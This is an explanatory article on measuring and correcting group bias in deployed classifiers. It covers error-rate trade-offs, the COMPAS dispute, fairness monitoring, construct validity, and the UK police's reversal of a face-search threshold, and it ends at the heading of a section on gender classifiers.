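# Finding and correcting group bias in deployed classifiers, and what the corrections leave unresolved

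## How errors are compared across groups, and what makes a measurement valid

A classifier is a computer model that sorts people, or data about them, into categories, or gives each person a score that someone uses to rank or flag them. A deployed classifier is one in real use. Police forces use them to match faces, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, employers to score interviews, and advertising platforms to decide who sees an ad. Their makers often report one average error rate, which can hide large differences between groups. If a model errs on 2% of the majority and 20% of a minority that makes up 5% of the population, the average is still under 3%. Disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring errors separately for each group, reveals the gap. A fairness correction is any change to the data, training, label, threshold or output intended to shrink that gap.

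When the predicted property is more common in one group than another, several reasonable measures of error cannot all be equal across the groups. Comparing errors also requires first checking whether the recorded "right answer" captures what people wanted to know.

### The counts and the rates

Suppose a classifier flags people as having some property, such as a disease or an unpaid debt, and its operator later learns who really had it. People with the property are true positives if the classifier flagged them and false negatives if it did not. People without the property are false positives if it flagged them and true negatives if it did not. The table gives the counts for two invented groups and the rates calculated from them.

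| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 300 | 150 |
| False negatives | 100 | 50 |
| False positives | 100 | 50 |
| True negatives | 500 | 750 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 16.7% | 6.25% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the property, and the selection rate is the share that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the classifier misses (100 of 400 in group A). The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom it flags (100 of 600). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who don't have the property (the same 100 people, out of the 400 flagged). The positive predictive value, or PPV, is one minus the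 false discovery rate, which is the chance that a flag is right.

Much of the confusion in public arguments about bias comes from using different denominators. The same 100 wrongly flagged people are 16.7% of those without the property, 25% of those flagged and 10% of the whole group, and an organisation can report any of these figures as its share of "false positives".

Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags, matches or selects. A score is calibrated across groups if the same score means the same chance of the outcome in each. Even with a calibrated score, flags can be right more often in one group than in another, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), because the groups can have different spreads of scores above the threshold. Suppose the only scores above the threshold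 are 0.6 and 0.9, and both are calibrated. In a group with 100 people at 0.6 and 300 at 0.9, 82.5% of flags are right, compared with 67.5% in a group with 300 people at 0.6 and 100 at 0.9.

Equal selection rates are a different kind of goal because they don't depend on who has the property. Chouldechova thinks they suit hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime.

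### Why the rates cannot all be equal

In the table, the two groups have the same false negative rate and the same false discovery rate, but a person without the property is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. A few lines of algebra show that the difference in base rates is enough to produce this gap, even without prejudice in the classifier.

Let a group have N people and base rate p, so that pN people have the property. The classifier finds all of them except the share it misses:

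TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

The PPV is TP/(TP + FP), which rearranges to give the number of false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who lack the property. Substituting both lines, N cancels and leaves the formula that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate for group A is 0.40/0.60 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.75, or 16.7%. For group B it is 0.20/0.80 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.75, or 6.25%. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, their false positive rates must also differ. The exception is a classifier that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

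An operator can close the gap by lowering group A's false positive rate to 6.25%. If the PPV stays at 75%, the formula then puts group A's false negative rate at about 72%, so the classifier finds about 113 of the 400 people with the property instead of 300. Alternatively, the operator can let the PPV differ between groups. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 25% in both groups, a flag is right 83% of the time in group A and 65% in group B, so whoever acts on the flags has reason to trust them less for group B. Equalizing selection rates doesn't resolve the conflict either. Flagging 300 people in each group at a PPV of 75% would require 225 true positives in group B, which has only 200 people with the property.

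### The COMPAS dispute

This result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe product used in US courts to score criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. It treated a score of 5 or more, meaning any score above "low", as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. By the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, at 28.0% compared with 47.7% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black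 defendants.

Northpointe answered that COMPAS was fair because a higher-risk label meant much the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own counts show this similarity. Among defendants with that label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were later arrested again. Both sides read the same table correctly. Its base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and putting each group's figures into the formula gives exactly the false positive rates that ProPublica reported.

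Chouldechova's paper made that connection and also showed how unequal error rates can affect penalties. Under a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people who do not reoffend equals the range of penalties times the gap in false positive rates. With a range of zero to twelve months, ProPublica's gap of 21 points would come to about two and a half months. Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

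*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a date-handling error in ProPublica's dataset inflated the two-year reoffending rate, which falls from 45.1% to 36.2% when corrected. The correction does not vindicate either side. It changes the PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of the complaint.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores, with no threshold involved. It sets three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who lack it. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the property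 and y the average score of people without it, each the same in both groups. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If the base rates differ, this must be true for two values of p, which is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning that prediction is perfect. The paper also shows that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The theorem applies whether the scores come from people or software.

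These proofs rule out full equality on every measure, but they still allow substantial improvement on any one of them. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that letting the two PPVs differ even slightly makes a wide range of error rates possible for Black defendants. She thought that giving up equal PPVs might be the better choice in at least some cases, while Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation.

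### How an operator monitors a live model

An audit such as ProPublica's covers a fixed set of past records. An organisation that runs a classifier can check it continually, which is useful because a gap that was small at launch may widen when the population changes or the vendor retrains the model.

Comparing errors across groups starts with choosing the groups. This takes judgement, because categories such as race and gender vary between cultures and over time. The best source is what people report about themselves, but many organisations do not hold that information. Guessing it from names or photographs introduces further errors.

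Next the operator needs outcomes, which often arrive late or for only some people. A lender, for example, learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on consumer lending in which gaps between groups computed on approved applicants notably understated the gaps among all applicants. Without outcomes, an operator can still compare selection rates and watch for shifts in the scores, but cannot compute a false positive rate.

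The next step is to calculate each metric with a confidence interval, because metrics for small groups can vary widely by chance. In the example above, 50 false positives among 800 people give a rate of 6.25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 8%. Five among 80 give the same rate, but the interval is about 3% to 14%, so a difference of several percentage points from another group could easily be due to chance. A common way to get such an interval is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the metric varies across them. *Fairmetrics* (2025) presents a software package for doing this, and explains that it was written because existing tools report only the metric.

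Last, the operator sets an alert level. *Bias drift for models in production*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services, describes one commercial routine. The customer picks a metric, such as the difference in selection rates, and an allowed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. Every two days the software computes the metric on the latest data, with a bootstrap interval around it, and raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the range. A gap of 0.15 with an interval from 0.11 to 0.19 triggers an alert, but the same gap with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28 does not. This rule reduces false alarms, but the lack of an alert is very weak evidence that a small group's gap is within the range, because the group's intervals will nearly always be wide.

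Detecting small, persistent excesses requires a different design. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a monitor that keeps a running total. Each new observation adds the amount by which the gap in selection rates exceeds 0.11, and the monitor raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.14 would trigger it at the fourth observation. The test used a simulated shift, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how well it would work on live data. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, developed monitors that estimate the fairness of a system whose inner workings are unknown, with an error bound that tightens as observations accumulate. The guarantee depends on the system behaving as a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state.

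It is hard to say how much of this works in practice. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring of all kinds, including fairness, in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated it on a live system. Detection and alerting were largely automatic, but finding the cause and responding still relied heavily on people. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST also called best practices and validated methods nascent in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which is mainly about generative AI. Narla notes that two widely used free toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, check a model at a single point in time. Amazon closed its monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features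 for existing ones, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*.

### Where a correction can enter

Once an operator has found a gap, there are five places to intervene.

- **Data.** Developers can collect more examples of a group, or give some records more weight in training, so that the model learns from a different mix.
- **Training objective.** The developer adds a penalty for group differences to the quantity that training minimises. In adversarial debiasing, for instance, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the main model's output, and the main model pays a penalty whenever the guess succeeds.
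- **Label.** The developer trains the model to predict something else.
- **Threshold.** The operator leaves the model alone and moves the cut-off, for everyone or separately for each group.
- **Output.** The operator adjusts what the system does with its predictions while it runs, for example by changing who receives an ad.

The choice of correction often depends on access. Changing the data, the objective or the label requires control over training, which buyers of a vendor's product rarely have, but they can usually change a threshold. Threshold changes are popular for this reason, and Narla's study tested one standard tool that sets a separate threshold for each group. The study covered eight evaluations in areas such as credit, criminal justice and education. Where the initial gap in selection rates was above 0.2, the tool reduced disparity in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset.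 Where the initial gap was below 0.05, it increased disparity in 3 of 4. All five failures among the large gaps became improvements when Narla either left out very small groups or fitted the thresholds on separate data, so measurement was part of the problem. Four cases with small initial gaps are too few to support a rule, but they are enough reason to measure disparity before trying to correct it.

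Correcting data can hide a disparity from the usual metrics. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual metrics then showed parity, but audit-study data still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

### Constructs and proxy labels

COMPAS is meant to estimate whether someone will reoffend, but the records show only whether police arrested the person again. The comparisons so far have assumed that we know who really has the property being predicted. Chouldechova raised this problem at the end of her paper, citing FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people in her data with no new arrest had probably committed new offences, and if police catch members of one group more often than another, comparing their error rates may be misleading.

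Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the social sciences' vocabulary for this problem into the study of algorithms. A construct is something a system is meant to measure but cannot observe directly, such as risk of reoffending, health need or job aptitude. Developers therefore train the model on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct, as arrests stand in for crimes. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurement captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come directly from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement.

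More data does not necessarily fix a mismatch between a measurement and what it is meant to measure. When a person's height is measured many times with a good ruler, the errors average out. Errors in heights from dating profiles do not average out, because men exaggerate more often than women and by more, so the error depends on gender. If an auditor used those heights to compare men and women, part of the difference would come from men's greater exaggeration.

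Reliability comes before validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of models that many US school districts use to score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. One respected New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though nobody's teaching changes that much in a year.

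They describe seven kinds of evidence for validity. The weakest is face validity, which is whether the results look plausible. Content validity is whether the measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else. Test scores, for example, are clearly related to good teaching but don't capture all of it. One widely used system for rating teachers also assumes that a pupil's score is roughly the district average plus the summed effects of present and past teachers, which may not be how learning works.

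Convergent validity is agreement with other, already validated measurements of the same construct. If a teacher receives a low score but excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents, the reviews are evidence against the score. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but this agreement would not show that the scores are valid, because the tools share a flaw. The same warning applies to much of the evidence that vendors offer. Discriminant validity means that a measurement does not agree too closely with measurements of other constructs. For example, a measure of social and economic status that tracked gender perfectly would be picking up something other than status.

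A measurement has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to build it, as height predicts weight. The usual test in machine learning instead checks whether a model can predict the same label for new people, and a model trained on the wrong label can score well on it. Hypothesis validity is closely related and means that the measurement supports what researchers already have good reason to believe, such as that poorer people tend to have worse health.

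Consequential validity, the most disputed of the seven, covers what happens when people act on the measurement. School districts have used teacher scores in decisions about jobs and resources, and some schools responded by teaching to the test. One such system also gave consistently lower scores to teachers in schools with more pupils who were non-white, poor or still learning English. One fair objection is that a thermometer can be accurate even if people misuse its readings. Jacobs and Wallach answer that measurements of this sort also change how people understand the construct, so that "good teacher" gradually comes to mean "teacher with a high score". They present validity as a matter of degree that needs argument. A wrong label does further damage in an audit, because every rate is calculated as if the label were true.

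Jacobs and Wallach's most far-reaching claim is that fairness is also a construct, and an essentially contested one, meaning that people understand it in conflicting ways and no measurement will settle which is right. On this reading, ProPublica and Northpointe held different ideas of fairness, rather than disagreeing about how to measure a shared one. Equal PPVs express the idea that a score should mean the same for everyone, equal error rates express the idea that mistakes should fall equally, and choosing between them is a choice of values. Jacobs and Wallach object to conducting that argument in mathematics because the people the system affects can hardly take part. The point is persuasive, but the proofs still hold, so even a court that has debated its values openly cannot have both kinds of equality while the base rates differ.

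### Validity as a condition for building the tool

Because a measurement can fail in so many ways, an operator might sensibly check it before making fairness corrections. Coston and colleagues argue that validity is a prerequisite for values such as fairness, because it is very hard to judge whether a system treats groups fairly when it predicts something other than what its users think. They sort the threats to validity into three kinds. Target misalignment means that the label differs from what the designers wanted to predict. Attribute misalignment means that the inputs have no plausible connection to the target, as in attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Population misalignment means that the people in the data differ from those the system will judge, which can entirely hide a gap in error rates between groups. In data on police stops in New York, for example, a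 model could have equal error rates among the people police had stopped but unequal ones among the city's residents.

From this they sketch a protocol of questions for an agency that is considering a predictive tool. The questions start with a description of the decision, then cover construct validity, the causal link between inputs and target, and the match between training data and future use, and end with the wider case for and against using an algorithm. Their running example is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The agency first states what it would ask an oracle that knew the future, such as whether this child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. It then compares that question with what the records hold. One candidate label is a second report about the same child. But a second report can be made when there was no harm, harm can go unreported,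 and families of colour and poor families draw more reports at the same level of risk. Another candidate, removal of the child from the home, exists only for cases that staff chose to investigate. The investigation can also change the outcome, because a family that gets help may do better, and a model that ignores this will screen out families that would benefit from help.

Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a checklist because a list of steps to finish before launch assumes that there will be a launch. Their proposal is still an outline, as they wrote the sample answers themselves and left the detailed questions to later work with practitioners. Proxies do not always fail such scrutiny. The developers of a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed that children it scored as being at higher risk of removal from home were also at higher risk of emergency visits or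 hospital stays for injury. They cited this as support for using removal as a label.

Generative AI makes measurement harder because a system that writes text has no short list of possible outputs and often no right answer to compare them with. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, start from four steps in designing a measurement: state the broad concern, define it precisely, turn the definition into a scoring procedure, and apply the procedure to data. They argue that researchers tend to skip the precise definition. They supply one by adapting a principle from political philosophy that divides any claim of unfairness into three parts: a harm or benefit, morally arbitrary factors, such as race, that should make no difference to it, and morally decisive factors that can justify a difference. Under this principle, a system is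 fair if people who are alike on the decisive factors face the same distribution of harms and benefits, regardless of the arbitrary ones.

The scheme also fits the older metrics. If the flag is treated as the harm, the principle requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups when the true outcome is the decisive factor, and equal selection rates when no factor is decisive.

Truong and colleagues then analysed three published measures of stereotyping in generated text. The first counts the words that distinguish a marginalised group from a "dominant" one. The second has a model complete the same sentence many times with one detail changed, such as "baker" instead of "accountant", and compares how positive the results sound. The third looks up each word's emotional weight in a list scored by psychologists. The three measures use scales that can't be compared with each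 other, and none has a stated level at which a difference becomes a problem. None treats any factor as decisive either, so any difference between groups counts as unfair, even between occupations, where some difference in tone may be reasonable. Truong and colleagues leave open which factors belong under which heading, because they think this depends on the setting and needs input from experts and from the communities the system affects.

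## UK police face search: raising the match threshold

Face identification avoids most of these problems with labels, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not. UK police use it to identify people in images from crimes. In tests, their software returned wrong people more often in searches for Black and Asian people than for white people, and more often for women than for men. Police chiefs reduced the gap in 2024 by raising the match threshold. They reversed the change a month later, because searches were producing fewer possible suspects.

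### From a photograph to a list of candidates

UK forces share the Police National Database, which includes photographs of people in police custody. The journalists Mark Wilding and Daniel Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (2025), put the number at more than 19 million, while POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts it at over 16.5 million. Forces have been able to search the photographs by face since 2014. After an update to the search algorithm in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men.

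A search begins with a probe image, a still picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a phone or social media. The software locates the face, turns its features into a numerical description and compares this with the description of each custody photograph, producing a similarity score for each comparison. The score measures resemblance, not the chance that both pictures show the same person, which also depends on whether the person is in the database.

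The threshold and a limit on how many candidates the software returns then determine what the police see. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer. Under police guidance, the result counts as intelligence, meaning a lead that needs other evidence before anyone acts on it.

Without a threshold, the software always returns the closest faces in its database, even if the person in the probe image has never been in custody. The threshold is meant to make such a search return no faces. When it fails, the search returns someone who looks like the person in the image, and who may become a suspect without knowing that a search took place.

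### The laboratory's test

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on the current software. It reports a test that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets under 18 who had agreed to take part. The actors and extras came from agencies. Each person reported their own ethnicity and gender. The photographs included custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures like those an officer might take in the street, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. Lighting and backgrounds varied in all but the custody-style portraits, but the pictures were generally good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The test database held about 180,000 real custody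 photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose own portrait was in the database, and 3,914 for people whose portrait was not. It reported two rates:

- **True positive identification rate:** among searches for people in the database, the share that returned the right person.
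- **False positive identification rate:** among searches for people not in the database, the share that returned anyone scoring above the threshold.

The second is a false positive rate as defined in the previous section, with each search treated as one case, so a search that returns five wrong people counts once.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. In two of the other three, the right person came second, and in the third the software could not process the face. So on good photographs of people who are in the database, the algorithm is close to perfect for every group. The laboratory's figures show differences between groups once a threshold applies.

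| | False positives at 0.70 | at 0.80 | at 0.85 | Right person found at 0.80 | at 0.85 | at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
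| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group. At 0.80 the gap in false positive rates between white people and the other two groups was far too large to be chance, as was the gap between Black women and Black men. An average for Black people would have hidden the second gap almost completely. The false positive rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

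The existence of the gaps is more certain than their exact ratios. Only 60 Black women took part, and given the standard error, their false positive rate of 9.9% could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The white figure of 0.04% probably comes from a single search out of about 1,600. The widely repeated claim that Black women had false positives almost 100 times as often as white women comes from dividing one uncertain number by another that is very close to zero.

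Nobody outside the police and the Home Office knows which of these columns describes everyday use. The laboratory does not give the threshold police use, and the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey. The laboratory said that thresholds for this kind of analysis should fall within the range police use, and it chose 0.80 for comparing false positives, which weakly suggests that 0.80 is realistic.

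### Why one threshold gives unequal errors

When the person searched for is not in the database, the search returns a false match if any stranger's photograph scores above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, this happened in 72% of searches for Black women and 8% of searches for white men. At 0.80, it happened in 10% of searches for Black women and none of those for white men. The laboratory measured this difference but did not investigate its cause.

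Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the gap in false positives because, in every group, false matches score below it. But it also discards some correct matches, whose scores differ between groups too, so it introduces a gap in missed matches. At 0.90 the software still found 99% of Asian men who were in the database but only 83% of Black men.

Raising the threshold benefits people in the database, who are less likely to be wrongly matched and aren't harmed by a missed match. But missed matches hinder investigations and harm victims whose cases go unsolved. On the laboratory's photographs, a smaller increase, from 0.80 to 0.85, would have cut false positives from 2.7% to 0.2% while losing only 1.6 percentage points of correct matches.

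In principle, police could instead set a separate threshold for each group. With a threshold of 0.85 for Black women, the software would find 98.0% of those in the database, with a false positive rate of 1.2%; with 0.80 for white women, it would find 98.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. But an operator would have to judge an unknown person's race and sex from the probe image before searching. In 2024, police applied one higher threshold to everyone.

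The rates above also group errors by the person in the probe image, but the harm falls on the person in the custody photograph, who is usually but not always from the same group. The National Physical Laboratory therefore counted the top wrong candidates by group at a threshold of 0.70. When all six groups supplied equal numbers of probe images, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. The laboratory then reweighted the probe images to match police arrests, in which about 69% of people in these groups were white men, 7% Asian men and 1% Black women. After reweighting, 29% of the wrong candidates were white men, 27% Asian men and 9% Black women.

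The laboratory concluded from this that the mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. The numbers support that conclusion for the make-up of the candidate lists. But Black women's share of the wrong candidates was about nine times their share of the searches, and a different mix of searches would not remove that disproportion.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

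Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. An earlier review by the same laboratory had found that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The chiefs' council then ordered a higher threshold, according to internal documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council recorded that the change significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender, but the article gives no figures for the reduction.

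Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. According to the documents, "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the decision the following month.

The strength of the forces' argument depends on how many of the lost results were correct, which we can't tell from the fall from 56% to 14%. Suppose the new threshold was 0.90 and real searches behaved like those in the laboratory, where that threshold produced no false positives and kept 92% of correct matches. A return rate of 14% would then mean that about 15% of searches were for people in the database. At the old threshold, those searches could have produced at most 15 of the 56 percentage points. The remaining 41 points, nearly three-quarters of all results, would have been lists containing only wrong people. In that case, the forces lost almost no real leads by raising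 the threshold.

The other possibility is that real probe images are much worse than the laboratory's. A blurred CCTV face may score poorly even against the same person's custody photograph. A high threshold would then exclude many correct matches, and the forces' complaint would be justified. They could have tested this by sampling the searches that returned no candidates after the change and checking how many of the excluded candidates were the right person. The published accounts mention no such check, and the number of possible matches is a poor substitute because false matches also increase it.

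The Home Office defended the system by pointing to human review and to a better algorithm it had already bought. It told Wilding and Boffey that people are involved at every step and that police take no further action until trained officers have reviewed the results. In the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, it added that policing was confident that training and established practice protected the public from the bias. It also asked the police inspectorate to check. It said the bias arose in "a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to assess while the operating threshold stays secret.

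Pete Fussey, a professor who had independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that wrong matches also waste police time. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

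As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is some evidence for the defence, but it relies on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. It also leaves out an unknown number of people whom police questioned and then cleared. The laboratory's test cannot settle the matter either, because it covered only the software's output and not human review.

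### The Idemia replacement

The replacement comes from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the same 401 people, the same photographs and nearly the same database, and the results were much better. Idemia scores matches on a different scale, so its thresholds are not comparable with Cognitec's. The highest score for a wrong match was 3,051, and the lowest for a correct match was 3,981. At any threshold between those two scores, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not.

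Prediction on these photographs was perfect, which is the exception that the proofs in the previous section allow. Predicting who will reoffend is different, because no available information comes close to separating the people who will from those who won't.

Outside that range, gaps between groups returned. The laboratory lowered the threshold to 2,010, where 5% of searches for people not in the database gave a false positive. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but only the difference by age was statistically significant, so the differences by ethnicity and gender could have been chance. At a much higher threshold, 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people. It found 90.2% of Black women, compared with 95.3% of Black men. The Home Office's statement that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias"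 is therefore true for a well-chosen threshold. If forces again ask for a setting that returns more candidates, some of the old problem could return.

The groups are also small. Even if none of 60 Black women has a false match, the true rate for Black women could be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. And the laboratory used the same photographs to identify the error-free range and then to report perfect accuracy. With a different set of people, the range might be narrower or disappear.

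In December 2025 the Home Office said it would test the new algorithm early in 2026 and expected it to be in operation that year. It is unclear whether the switch has happened. In November 2026 police inspectors still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the Cognitec software remained in use for at least part of the period they examined.

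### How far the test resembles a real search

Because identity can be checked, the laboratory knew for certain whether each result was right. The remaining doubt is whether the people and pictures in the test resemble those in actual police searches. Coston and colleagues call a mismatch of this kind population misalignment.

The most obvious difference is that the national database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test. Each added photograph could be a close lookalike, so false positives should be more common in practice at the same threshold. This applies to Idemia as well, since its error-free range depended on the most similar stranger among 180,000 photographs.

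The mix of faces differs too, and the National Physical Laboratory notes that this can change the gaps between groups. Its test database had equal numbers of each group, but the real one presumably looks more like police arrests. If it does, it has around 13 million photographs of white men, more than 400 times as many as in the test, and around 190,000 of Black women, about six times as many. A white man who is not in the database would then have far more possible lookalikes in it, so the gap between these two groups could be much smaller in live searches than in the test. This is a rough calculation from arrest figures, and only a test on the real database could confirm it. But it means that the test results of 9.9% for Black women and 0.0% for white men can't be taken as the error rates in actual police searches.

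Image quality probably matters most. All the test pictures showed the whole face, in focus, with the eyes open. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the police inspectorate found users submitting blurred images and images with several faces. A threshold that gives no errors on selfies could miss many people on CCTV. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold accordingly.

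Figures from actual use are few and hard to reconcile. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's findings that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% recorded before the brief change in 2024. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. The two figures may count different things, because a candidate list from the software becomes a lead only if an operator thinks one of the faces is right. If so, the figures are consistent with most lists containing nobody useful.

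### When a match becomes more than a lead

The Home Office's defence depends on people catching the software's mistakes. In November 2026 the inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a report on how police forces and the National Crime Agency handle these searches, officially called retrospective facial recognition (RFR). According to Bot Mutiny's account, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors warned that people could be wrongly identified or arrested.

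These findings do not give a rate of wrongful arrest, and "a small number of cases" may be a small share of nearly 300,000 searches. But they weaken the argument for keeping the lower threshold, which produces more wrong candidates, and more of them from some groups. That argument depends on a trained person removing the wrong candidates. If the investigator believes that the match is evidence, this safeguard is missing where the software's errors are most unequal.

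Human review is also weak for a reason the inspectors' findings only touch on. The software picks out the strangers who look most like the person in the probe image, so the operator has to reject the most confusable faces. The larger the database, the closer the resemblance. Reviewers would need to be very good at rejecting these faces, and equally good for every group, to cancel the gap that the software leaves. The laboratory did not test whether they are.

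Ben Russell, the chiefs' council's lead on face recognition, responded that police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities. The inspectors also found that the law had not kept up and that no comprehensive statute governs these searches. A week before their report, the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of such technologies in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

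A watchdog would need records, and these are patchy. According to CaraComp's account of the inspection, police do not always log their searches. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data protection regulator's audits found weaker compliance for searches of stored images than for live cameras, and called for clearer record keeping. To know how often a match is wrong in practice, a force has to record which candidates its officers pursued and which of them turned out to be the right person. It could then calculate the false discovery rate for each group at the threshold it uses, and see how many good leads it would lose by raising that threshold.

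## Commercial gender classifiers: an outside audit and the vendors' retraining

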